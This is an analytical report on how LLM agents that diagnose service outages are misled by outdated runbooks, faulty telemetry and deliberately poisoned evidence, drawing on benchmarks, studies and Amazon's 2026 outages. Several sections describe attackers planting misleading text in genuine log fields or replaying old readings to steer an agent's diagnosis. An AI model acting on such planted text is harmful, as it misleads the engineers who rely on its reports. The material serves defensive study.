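# Poisoned and stale evidence in AI-driven incident diagnosis

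## How a language model diagnoses an incident, and what it takes on trust

Root-cause analysis is the search for the fault that started an incident and produced its symptoms. An incident here means an unplanned failure or slowdown of an online service. On-call engineers have traditionally done this search by hand, which is slow. A large service consists of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one often causes errors in another, and failed hardware, network problems and software bugs can all produce similar symptoms. Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* that a successful diagnosis needs the symptoms in the incident report, additional diagnostic data, and enough expertise to know which data to collect and how.

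Some early attempts to automate diagnosis gave a language model only the title and description of an incident. Roy and colleagues, working with Microsoft's production incidents, let the model fetch data itself, and many later systems do the same. In this report, a diagnosing agent, or "the agent", is a language model that queries tools in a loop, reads the results and reports a cause.

### What the agent reads

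Much of the agent's evidence is telemetry, which consists of the metrics, logs and traces that a running system records about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled at intervals, such as processor use or the share of requests that fail. Logs are lines of text that a program writes, such as an error message with the time and a username. A trace follows one request from service to service and records how long each call took and, in some systems, whether it succeeded.

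These records only partly overlap. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs out of memory without crossing any metric threshold but leaves a burst of memory-clearing messages in its log. The telemetry is also far too large for a model to read in full. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), half an hour of telemetry extracted from one widely used test set came to roughly 2 GB. An agent therefore works only from the extracts it queries.

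Other evidence comes from records that people or deployment tools keep. A runbook gives instructions for recognising and fixing a known kind of incident. A change record lists what somebody changed and when. A topology record lists which services exist, where they run and which other services they depend on. For *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) assembled their topology record by hand from architecture documents, deployment files and configuration files.

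A diagnosis can depend heavily on the topology record. In one of Wang and colleagues' worked cases, one program instance was slow while its neighbour on the same machine was healthy, so the model ruled out the machine and attributed the fault to the instance. That inference holds only if the two instances shared a machine, and the model's only evidence for this was the declared topology. When the researchers removed the step that groups instances by machine and by service, accuracy on that system fell by 37.3 percentage points.

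### From alert to report

Roy and colleagues built their agent on ReAct, a common design for agents that work in a loop. In each round, the model writes a short piece of reasoning (a thought), names a tool and its input (an action), and receives the tool's output as text (an observation). It then writes the next thought based on that observation and everything it has already read. Roy and colleagues capped the loop at 20 rounds.

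An alert usually starts the run, often because a metric has crossed a threshold. The opening prompt contains the alert, the task and a description of the tools. The topology record is useful early because the agent has to know what the failing service depends on before it can look there. The agent then queries telemetry. Wang and colleagues gave their model seven lookup tools that return data such as one metric over time, the graph of calls between services, or a sample of raw log lines, and an eighth tool that submits the answer. The agent checks the change record to find out why a component began to malfunction when it did. It can use a runbook both early on, as a list of things to check, and at the end, as the source of the proposed fix.

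The model may compare one log line with another, but the basic loop has no separate step to check whether an observation is true, complete or current.

### An invented incident with sound evidence

The following incident is invented. A shop's checkout service calls a payments service, which calls a database. The payments service keeps a pool of open database connections, and each payment uses one while its query runs. At 14:02 a configuration change cuts the pool from 100 connections to 10. At 14:05 the checkout failure rate rises from 0.2% to 12%, and an alert starts the agent.

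The agent looks up the topology record and finds that checkout depends on payments, which depends on the database. Traces of failed checkouts show that the time was spent on calls to payments. The agent then queries the payments log and finds repeated errors in which payments timed out waiting for a free connection.

A pool can run out of connections because the database has slowed down and each payment holds its connection for longer, because many more customers have arrived, or because the pool has shrunk. The agent therefore checks the database. A slowdown would lengthen query times, and a surge of customers large enough to use up 100 connections would show as heavy load, but query times and load are both normal. The remaining explanation is that the pool shrank, and the change record lists the cut at 14:02, three minutes before the errors rose.

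The numbers can also be made to fit. Suppose each payment holds a connection for 50 milliseconds. Ten connections can then serve 200 payments a second, while 100 could serve 2,000. If 227 payments arrive each second, 27 of them, or about 12%, fail.

The agent reports that payments ran out of connections because of the 14:02 change. It finds the payments runbook's procedure for reverting a setting and proposes restoring the pool to 100. It needed the change record, the payments log and the database readings together to reach this diagnosis. The change record alone would have shown only that the change happened shortly before the failure, and on a busy day a dozen changes might precede any given failure. The log alone left several explanations open, and the normal database load only ruled out the database as the cause.

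| Evidence | What the agent concludes from it | What the agent takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Checkouts began to fail at 14:05 | The error rate counts real failed checkouts |
| Topology record | Payments and the database are the places to look | The listed dependencies are the present ones |
| Traces | Failed checkouts wait on payments | The recorded requests resemble the rest |
| Payments log | Payments found no free connection | Payments produced the message, and no outsider chose its content |
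| Database metrics | The database is neither slow nor overloaded | The readings are recent and come from the right database |
| Change record | The pool shrank at 14:02 | The list is complete and the clocks agree |
| Runbook | Reverting the setting is the repair | The instructions fit the version now running |

Any entry in the right-hand column can be false because a record is out of date, a fault has damaged it, or somebody has planted it. The agent could then follow the same steps and reach a wrong answer.

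### Reporting a cause and acting on it

The harm a wrong answer does depends partly on what the agent may do next. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, sorts such systems into levels. The lowest level is a read-only assistant that retrieves and summarises information. At higher levels, systems recommend queries, hypotheses and manual procedures, then draft repairs and configuration changes. The highest level is a controller that applies changes and checks the results in a continuous loop. The survey defines each level by which tools can read, which can write, and which gates the agent cannot bypass.

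In the checkout incident, an agent without write access would give its report to an engineer, who would decide whether to restore the pool. An agent with write access could restore the pool itself. Bilal and colleagues propose that any such action go through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, with conditions that trigger an automatic reversal.

The survey describes actual deployments only in general terms. Early systems mainly grouped events, analysed incidents afterwards or helped engineers write queries, while later ones have evolved into agents that call operational tools and change configurations directly. Whether an agent can make changes depends on the permissions its operator grants, so the same agent may be limited to reporting in one company and allowed to act in another. The agents that Wang and colleagues and Riddell and colleagues tested could only read and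 report. This fits the assessment by Bilal and colleagues, who judge the evidence comparatively strong for diagnosis and much less complete for systems that execute changes.

### How accurate agents are

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark of 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 GB of telemetry. In each case, the model receives half an hour of telemetry and must identify when the fault began, which component it occurred in, why it happened, or some combination of these. An answer is correct only if every requested item matches, with the time accurate to within a minute. In January 2025, the leading agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases.

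Scores have since risen considerably. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, a third-party tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. Wang and colleagues used ordinary code to find the anomalies first, then had the model reason over short summaries. This approach reached 43.9% with one model and 40.6% with another, while the original benchmark's methods solved at most 15.2% with the same two models. *DataTrace* (2026), a paper from November, still describes strong models as resolving well under half of the cases.

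Another test gives a similar impression for live-style incidents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services. IBM built the dataset, according to a post on Hugging Face. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 led with a score of 47%. This score differs from the share of incidents solved because an answer that misses any true cause scores zero, and an answer that finds them all loses marks for each wrong component it adds, according to BestHub's *First Enterprise IT Ops Agent Benchmark Shows Claude Leads with Just 47%*.

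Scores are much higher on *RCA Bench*, the vendor Edge Delta's own test, where GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have a perfect 1.000 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 0.991. These models are newer, so part of the difference may be real progress. But GPT-5.5 scores 0.917 on the vendor's test and 46% on the Kubernetes one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.925 and 30%. Scores for the same model depend heavily on the test, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that a model would diagnose incidents perfectly elsewhere.

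Even a single benchmark average can mislead, because accuracy can vary widely between the systems being diagnosed. Using the same model, Wang and colleagues' method solved 62.7% of cases on the telecom system and 29.7% on the online market. Hu, Liu and Fu (*Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, 2026) audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems, and warn engineers not to treat the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system.

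Tests on written incident reports are even harder to interpret. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports from five cloud systems, removed sentences that revealed the root cause, and asked eight models to state it. They scored the answers by similarity to the engineers' wording. On the measure meant to capture meaning, every model's most confident answers averaged between 77 and just over 82 out of 100 on every system, so the measure hardly separates good models from poor ones. Tran and colleagues also point out that an answer can resemble the engineers' wording and still name the wrong cause.

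### Why agents fail on sound evidence

Some failures on these benchmarks come from incomplete evidence rather than faulty reasoning, because evidence can be accurate and still not contain the answer. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a vendor's critique, argues that the benchmark has gaps in its evidence and that some causes are hard to identify from the data supplied.

Missing evidence explains only some of the failures. When Wang and colleagues' system failed on single-fault cases, the true component was absent from the model's evidence 22.5% of the time. In 35% of the failures the model picked a component further down the chain because its symptoms were more prominent, in 21% it chose the wrong reason, and in 14% it misread how the fault had spread. The two models mostly failed on the same cases. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer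 at Anthropic, reports a similar weakness in practice, saying that language models are excellent at observing logs and traces but struggle to tell causation from correlation.

Riddell and colleagues set out to isolate the reasoning. They gave six open-weight models ready-made alerts from a single known fault, together with the system's topology, and ran 48,000 diagnoses. The best first guesses named both the right place and the right type of fault in 31% of cases on the simpler system and 3.5% on the harder one. GPT-5 then labelled about 3,000 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four of these went with the clearest drops in accuracy, at least 15 percentage points each. In terms of the checkout incident they would look like this:

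- anchoring: the agent settles on the database at once, because the errors mention connections;
- stalling: it repeats the same query and makes no progress;
- arbitrary selection of evidence: it builds its case on a few alerts with no good reason for choosing those;
- failure to update: it goes on blaming the database after reading that load is normal.

These are associations, and a hard incident may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. The models were also small by current standards, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Surprisingly, accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld the traces, apparently because the traces, though genuine, led the models to focus on calls between services and neglect other links.

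Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found much the same pattern in 5,000 runs across nine agent designs. Agents reached wrong diagnoses by omitting evidence, misreading it, or reasoning without support. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't read its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed a service affected by the fault. Correct answers can also be poorly supported. Lu and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original benchmark, in which agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but followed a verified path from cause to symptom in only 61.5%.

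Gopal and Krishnan separated reasoning from evidence most clearly. They extracted the anomalies once and gave the same set to every version of their agent. They then used labelled failures from one deployment to derive rules about which patterns in the data point to which fault, gave the agent those rules, and tested it on a second deployment. The share of cases solved rose from 14.10% to 35.90%. The telemetry had not changed, so at least those extra cases had been failing because the agent lacked the rules for reading it.

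An agent can misdiagnose an incident even when the evidence is sound, so a wrong diagnosis does not by itself show that the evidence was bad. To test whether bad evidence caused the error, an investigator has to run the same agent on the same incident with the sound evidence and with the bad evidence, repeating both runs enough times to account for the agent's usual errors.

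## What makes evidence stale, corrupted or poisoned

The right fix for wrong evidence depends on why it is wrong. Stale evidence was true of the system when it was recorded but no longer is. Corrupted telemetry is wrong or incomplete because of an unintended fault. Poisoned evidence is evidence that somebody planted or altered to mislead whoever reads it.

Stale, corrupted or poisoned evidence could have spoiled the diagnosis of the checkout incident. The topology record would be stale if it still listed a database that payments stopped using last month. A failing collector might corrupt the error count by losing half of the payments errors. An attacker who knows that payments copies usernames into its error messages might poison those messages by blaming the database in a username they register.

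An investigator can tell stale, corrupted and poisoned evidence apart by asking whether the record is authentic, who chose its content and whether it is still true. A record is authentic if it came from the source it names and nothing has altered it since.

| Kind of evidence | Is the record authentic? | Who chose its content? | Is it still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | The system or its staff | Yes |
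| Stale | Yes | The system or its staff | No, but it once was |
| Corrupted | Yes if the source misread; no if the damage came later | Nobody; a fault caused the error | It was wrong or incomplete on arrival |
| Poisoned by forgery or alteration | No | The attacker | Usually not |
| Poisoned through an untrusted field | Yes | The attacker, for that field | The event is real, but the text may be false |
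| Missing | There is no record | Nobody | There is nothing to judge |

Poisoned evidence takes up two rows because an attacker can either forge a record or insert content into a genuine one. Many genuine records contain an untrusted field, a part whose content an outsider can choose, such as the username in an error message.

A record's authenticity does not determine whether it is true. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) set up trials on live test networks where the two differed. In some trials the network worked as intended, but the researchers supplied readings from the wrong router or swapped in a different record, so the evidence pointed to a true conclusion that it could not properly establish. In other trials they kept genuine readings from before a network fault, so authentic evidence pointed to a false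 conclusion.

The categories can overlap. An attacker who replays yesterday's healthy readings during today's failure is using stale evidence to poison the diagnosis. The distinction is still useful because a team can reduce staleness by updating its records more often, but this doesn't stop an attacker from writing to them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, listing tampering with telemetry under data poisoning and the drift of a search index under changes in the model's behaviour over time.

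### When evidence is missing

Missing evidence is often easier to notice than stale evidence. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) make this point about coding agents in *EA-Graph*. Deleting a file usually breaks the build. The program still builds if somebody changes one value in a lookup table, but anything an agent verified using the old value may now be false.

Missing telemetry can be much harder to notice than a missing file. An empty error log could mean that payments had no errors, or that the collector had stopped. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend recording whether the search ran and found nothing, the instrument was unavailable, the agent lacked access, or the collection failed. Their advice draws on experience with agents at an X-ray research facility, but they do not measure how much it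 helps.

A workable test for separating missing from corrupted evidence is whether the agent can see the gap. If it can, the evidence is missing. If a fault left a gap but the record still looks complete, the evidence is corrupted. If somebody deleted lines to hide something, the evidence is poisoned.

### Four different times

To judge whether a record is still true, the agent needs to know when the event happened, when a system recorded it, when the agent retrieved it, and what period the claim covers. These times are easy to confuse.

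OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a specification for log records, has separate fields for the first two, one for the time of the event according to the clock at its source and one for the time when the collection system observed it. The event time is optional because the source may not supply one. If a receiving system stores only one time, the specification recommends the event time if present and the observed time otherwise. Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping* follows the same order, and uses the time of arrival if the record has neither. An agent that reads a single timestamp may therefore not know which of the three it has.

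If the entry for the 14:02 cut to the connection pool had no event time and the collector picked it up at 14:07, the cut would appear to have come two minutes after checkouts began to fail. The agent could then rule out the cut, even though it was the true cause.

The retrieval time shows only when the agent got its answer, not when the reading was taken. He and Yu (2026), in *Before Agents Act*, point out that a check may read a system's state when it starts and finish seconds or minutes later. In one of their examples, a database check takes its reading immediately and then needs 10 seconds to process it. If that reading is valid for only 8 seconds, it expires before the agent receives it.

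How long a claim holds depends on what it is about. The claim that payments uses a particular database may hold for years, while the claim that query times are normal may hold for seconds. In an invented example of switching to a backup database, He and Yu allow 30 seconds for a reading of how the database machines are arranged, but only 5 seconds for a reading of how far the backup lags behind. Such periods are estimates, and He and Yu stress that a reading can be false even within its period, because somebody may have changed the system by hand a moment after the check.

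Du and colleagues recommend storing each past incident with its event time, recording time and period of validity. An investigator can then separate the information the agent had when it acted from information that arrived later.

### Why age and staleness differ

A record is stale if the thing it describes has changed since the record was made, so its age matters only in combination with how quickly that thing changes.

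In a simple model, changes happen at random at an average rate of λ, and no change restores an earlier state. A record of age t is then still true with probability e^(−λt). A six-month-old record of something that changes about once a year has a 61% chance of being right, while a three-hour-old record of something that changes about once an hour has a 5% chance. Both figures are probably too high during an incident, since a recent change may have caused it.

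*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested the effect of data age in a simulated company whose software licences, staff, prices and contracts kept changing. The agent answered many questions from a cache, a stored copy of the data. The researchers counted a freshness error when an answer was wrong when given but had been right when the system last refreshed the data behind it. With scheduled refreshes, the agent made 7, 4 and 4 such errors using caches that were 1, 14 and 28 days old. When the researchers turned the refreshes off, errors with the 28-day cache rose from 4 to 45.

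The cache's age mattered so little because the system kept replacing its contents. It refreshed licence assignments every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. The experiment shows that a cache's build date is a poor guide to whether its contents are current. It does not show that old records are safe, because the fast-changing records never got old. The data was simulated and the test used one model, so the error counts are not estimates for real incidents.

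A change to something nearby does not prove that a record is stale. Hsu and colleagues generated software projects with 96 behaviours each, then changed parts of the code and data that those behaviours relied on. Flagging every behaviour that used a changed file caught about 88 of the 96, although the changes affected only about 17. The other flagged behaviours needed a new check and would have passed it.

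Sometimes the agent cannot do that check. For example, a runbook may depend on a setting that has changed, and the agent may lack permission to read the new value. Hsu and colleagues give this situation a separate label, "unprovable", so that the agent does not have to guess whether the claim still holds. They also record the strength of the original evidence separately from its freshness, because a change this morning may have made a claim false even if a careful test fully established it last month.

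### Some hard cases

A four-year-old runbook for restoring the connection pool is still sound evidence if nobody has altered it and its steps still work. Its age is a good reason to check it, but age isn't a defect in itself.

A cached snapshot can contain an old reading even if the agent requested it a second ago. He and Yu describe a hypothetical case in which two monitoring services get their data through the same proxy, a program that relays readings. The proxy has stalled, so both services answer new queries with the same old value. If the value keeps its original timestamp and is no longer true, it is stale. If the proxy gives it the current time, the record is corrupted, because no reading was taken at that time. If the true value happens not to have changed, the agent will reach the right answer by luck.

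A genuine log line may also contain text that an attacker wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) examines this problem in cloud storage logs. Anyone who requests a file chooses the file name in the request, and the requesting program supplies a description of itself. The cloud provider correctly copies both into the log verbatim. The paper therefore separates the fields that a client supplies from those that the provider determines itself.

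Such a line is good evidence that somebody sent the text, but no evidence that the text is true. A test for alteration would find nothing wrong, because nobody altered the record. The line counts as poisoned if the sender meant to mislead its reader. A strange username that a customer picked innocently is not poisoned, though the username field is just as untrusted.

An accurate incident report can still suggest a stale conclusion. For example, a closed report may record that a particular command fixed a payments failure in March. That record remains true, but a reader may also infer that the command fixes failures of this kind, which may no longer be true if the team has since replaced the payments software. Du and colleagues recommend using past incidents as a source of hypotheses and diagnosing the current failure from current evidence.

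### How much an unreliable report is worth

An agent often cannot tell whether a particular report is bad, but it can allow for the possibility. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing a report if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it.

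Suppose the hypothesis is that the database caused an incident, and the report is a log message that lists the database as the cause. The message appears with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 18. If databases cause 20% of incidents, the prior odds are 0.25. Multiplying them by 18 gives posterior odds of 4.5, or a probability of 0.82.

Now suppose the log message is sometimes uninformative. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, studied how far results from imperfect instruments can support a hypothesis. According to *Formal Models of Inference*, their 2003 model treats an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. In that model a reliable instrument is always right, whereas the log message here can mislead even when it is working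 normally.

Say the message is uninformative with probability 0.3, and that it then appears half the time whatever the cause. The new ratio is:

(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.78 / 0.185 ≈ 4.2

The probability that the database is at fault now rises only to 0.51, mainly because the ratio's denominator has grown. The message was strong evidence because it rarely appeared when the database was healthy, and it now appears in those cases nearly four times as often. An agent that still used the ratio of 18 would be far too confident.

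The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 incidents, along with a case in which an attacker controls the message.

| Condition of the message | Messages in 200 database faults | Messages in 800 other incidents | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a database fault after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 180 | 40 | 18 | 0.82 |
| Uninformative with probability 0.3 | 156 | 148 | 4.2 | 0.51 |
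| Under an attacker's control with probability 0.3 | 180 | 268 | 2.7 | 0.40 |

Stale readings are usually less random than coin flips, because they tend to show the system as it was before the incident. Suppose a reading of "healthy" has probability 0.95 when the database is healthy and 0.1 when it is faulty, a ratio of 9.5 in favour of a healthy database. If 30% of readings date from before the incident and all of those are "healthy", the ratio falls to about 2.6. If that 30% were coin flips instead, it would fall only to about 3.7.

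An attacker does more damage than a coin flip because the attacker plants the message only when it is false. If the database is at fault, the attacker has no need to plant anything and the message appears as often as usual, but if the database is healthy, the attacker makes sure the message appears. All the planted messages therefore go into the column for other incidents, which rises from 40 to 268.

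At worst, a random fault lowers the ratio to 1, which makes the message worthless. An attacker who also deletes the message whenever it is true can push the ratio below 1, and the message should then make the agent less inclined to blame the database. With these numbers, the ratio falls below 1 once the probability that the attacker is in control exceeds about 46%.

A second report also helps much less against an attacker. Two messages that each have a ratio of 4.2 and fail independently have a combined ratio of about 18, which brings the probability back to 0.82. But if the same attacker can plant both, the combined ratio is still only about 2.7, so the second message adds nothing.

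## Outdated runbooks and wikis

An agent usually gets a runbook either through a link in the alert or by searching the team's documents for text that resembles the incident. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a system at Amazon Web Services that had both.

### How search finds a runbook

Before any incident, a program cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is about. The vectors in D’Antonio and Xie's system had 1,536 numbers each. When an alert arrives, the program converts the query in the same way and compares the two vectors. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the passage vector d and the query vector q:

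cos(d, q) = (d · q) / (|d| |q|)

The highest-scoring passages go into the model's prompt. D’Antonio and Xie gave their agent five and instructed it to consult the runbook before using any other tool.

The score depends only on the text of the passage and the query, so the runbook for an old database will score just as high for the same query after the team replaces that database. The outdated page may even score higher than its replacement, for example because it quotes the error message in full and the newer page paraphrases it. D'Antonio and Xie's search also favoured passages that differed from those it had already picked, to avoid repetition. Old and new versions of a procedure are often nearly identical, so a search like this could return the old one and leave out the new one.

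Outdated instructions are a familiar problem. *FixItFlow* (2026), which presents a system for drafting troubleshooting guides from past incidents, lists outdated commands among the reasons guides vary in quality. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies 92 real guides and lists quality problems among the main obstacles to automating them.

Some outdated steps produce errors that alert the agent. Roy and colleagues let their agent work from a team's own troubleshooting article, which contained the steps, sample database queries and the database's address. The agent's first query sometimes failed, but it read the error message and corrected the query. A runbook command that no longer exists would often produce an error too. The agent gets no such warning from a command that still runs but no longer helps.

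### A runbook from before the migration

Suppose the payments service in the checkout incident used to have a database that stalled every few weeks, and each time, payments ran out of connections. An engineer wrote a runbook page saying that if payments times out waiting for a connection, the database has stalled and the responder should fail over (switch to the backup copy). This was good advice then, but the team has since migrated to a database that hardly ever stalls, and nobody has updated the page.

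As before, the configuration change at 14:02 cuts the connection pool from 100 to 10. The agent searches the runbooks for the error in the payments log, and the old page ranks first because it quotes that error. The page gives a cause and a remedy, and the symptoms it describes match the incident. An agent that accepts the page's explanation may report a stalled database without checking the query times or the change record.

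An engineer who trusts the report, or the agent itself if it has write access, then fails over the new database. Suppose the switch interrupts all payments for 30 seconds. The ten connections were still serving 200 payments a second, so the failover adds 6,000 failed payments. The pool still has ten connections afterwards, and 12% of payments keep failing. The result could be worse if the runbook's command pointed payments at the old backup copy and that copy was still running, because payments would read records from before the migration.

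### The Amazon outages of March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several outages. The longest lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to complete purchases. According to Amazon, one of the recent incidents involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

Amazon's statement does not identify the outage, the engineer's task or the advice. The tool may have been diagnosing a fault or advising on a routine change. The word "inferred" also leaves open whether the wiki contained the bad instruction or the tool drew a wrong conclusion from something else on the page.

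Amazon also says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let an engineering team's user error have a broader impact than it should have. The two claims are compatible. Better limits on the damage would have contained this error and others like it, whatever led the engineer to make it. But the engineer did act on the advice, so a current wiki might have prevented this outage.

The statement was a reply to a Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, about a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and gave "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to the newspaper, the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. It says that none of the incidents involved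 AI-written code and that the newspaper corrected some of its initial assertions. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon gave similar denials to Fortune.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the meeting document, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It also cites a CNBC report on an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

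The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different incidents. The briefing note covered a trend over several months, while Amazon's statement covers a few outages within about a week. The trend could be real even if only one outage that week involved an AI tool. But the two accounts contradict each other on the approval requirement.

The account of the wiki episode comes from Amazon, which had some reason to blame an old document instead of the AI tool. No independent investigation has settled how much each contributed. The episode is still useful evidence that an AI tool can pass outdated information from a wiki to an engineer who acts on it.

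The Content Wrangler's *AI Didn't Create Documentation Debt — It Exposed It* reports a similar case second-hand, from an unnamed client whose tool guides security teams through live breaches. The tool told one team to isolate a server using a parameter that engineers had retired months earlier, and told a customer to turn on an encryption setting that the engineers had phased out. The engineers first suspected that the model had invented the instructions. They traced them to outdated documentation only when they compared the retrieved text with the current product.

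### How often outdated text overrides a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often a single outdated document makes a model abandon an answer it gets right without the document. Despite the title, the documents are stale rather than poisoned evidence, because nobody wrote them to mislead.

The researchers collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a question, the current answer, the old answer, and a short document supporting each answer. They first asked the model each question without a document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with the outdated document in the prompt, and counted an answer as overturned if it was no longer correct.

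The table shows the results for four open-weight models and GPT-5.5. The models were instructed to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
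| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every domain correctly without a document, but it gave up most of its correct medical answers when given one. Its samples outside medicine are too small for firm comparisons.

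The study tested twelve models on medical knowledge without documents, and all of them did well on advice that had changed long ago. Their accuracy on recent changes ranged from 61% to 90%, so a team has good reason to give a model documents. When the researchers gave six open-weight models the up-to-date medical document, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes, and no correct answer became wrong.

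The instruction to follow the document explains much of the damage, but not all of it. In medicine, with a plain heading and no such instruction, the outdated document still overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 75% and 66%. In software, the rates without the instruction were 29% and 16%. An operator who tells an agent to treat the runbook as the authority may therefore make outdated pages more harmful.

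Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the two small models could recognise outdated advice. They showed each model the medical recommendations with their dates and asked it to label them current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain and only one superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

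The models often followed advice that they had labelled uncertain or superseded. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer unaided, it labelled the outdated recommendation uncertain in 49. It still answered 36 of those wrongly when told to follow the document. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35 of 53 wrongly after labelling the advice superseded. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so neither model had its label in context when it answered. Llama also applied its label so indiscriminately that the label hardly shows it recognised outdated advice.

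Dates alone helped little. For 50 of the changes, the researchers kept the document and question the same and moved only the model's assumed current date from before the change to after it. The two large models should have switched from the old answer to the new one every time, but Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. Both switched in all 50 when a small table contained that statement. The small models improved much less.

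To test whether the date caused these decisions, the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the answering date from one prompt into an otherwise identical prompt with the other date. In both large models, this shifted the preference almost entirely to the answer that fitted the copied date. Copying the representation of the document's own date changed almost nothing. The test covered at most 20 cases per model, chosen because the model already handled them correctly.

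A date on a runbook page is a weak safeguard if the model has to infer what the date implies. A statement such as "applies only to the database we used before March" is much easier to use, but somebody has to add it when the database changes, because the original writer could not have known when the advice would expire.

The researchers also changed the search to weigh a document's date as heavily as its similarity and to give a small bonus for wording that marked an earlier version as superseded. With correct dates, this lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points across two models in law and medicine. In the case with the largest drop, the share was still 54%. With wrong dates, the search never chose the current document.

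### What carries over to runbooks

The documents in this experiment were not runbooks, and the models could not query anything. Software, the domain nearest to incident diagnosis, had the lowest rates for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. The medical rates in particular are a poor estimate of how often an outdated runbook would mislead a current agent.

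Two differences from outdated medical advice matter most. A model may have learned in training that doctors no longer recommend a treatment, but it cannot have learned which database a private company uses, so it has no correct answer of its own to compare with an outdated runbook. This makes the runbook's errors harder to detect, but a diagnosing agent can also check the live system, which makes them easier to detect. In the checkout incident, normal query times would contradict the runbook's claim that the database had stalled.

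The models used current documents almost perfectly but could not reliably tell when to stop using outdated ones. This is the result that applies best to incident diagnosis. It is still unclear whether access to telemetry corrects this failure, and a fair test would need an agent, real tools and runbooks with outdated instructions.

### Letting an agent propose edits

Teams could keep runbooks current by having an agent help write them. D'Antonio and Xie tried this for 17 weeks with eight on-call engineers who ran a data reporting service. For the first eight weeks, the agent read each new ticket, consulted the runbook and posted an assessment, typically within 36 seconds. For the next nine weeks, a second agent also reviewed each resolved ticket. It compared the first agent's assessment with what the engineers had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook, and proposed an edit.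 An engineer could turn the proposal into a change request, which went through the team's normal review.

The table adds up their weekly figures.

| | Assessments only (8 weeks) | Assessments and proposed edits (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Change requests for the documentation | 28 | 21 |
| Change requests per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Words in the documentation, first to last week | 61,392 to 75,662 | 75,892 to 81,858 |
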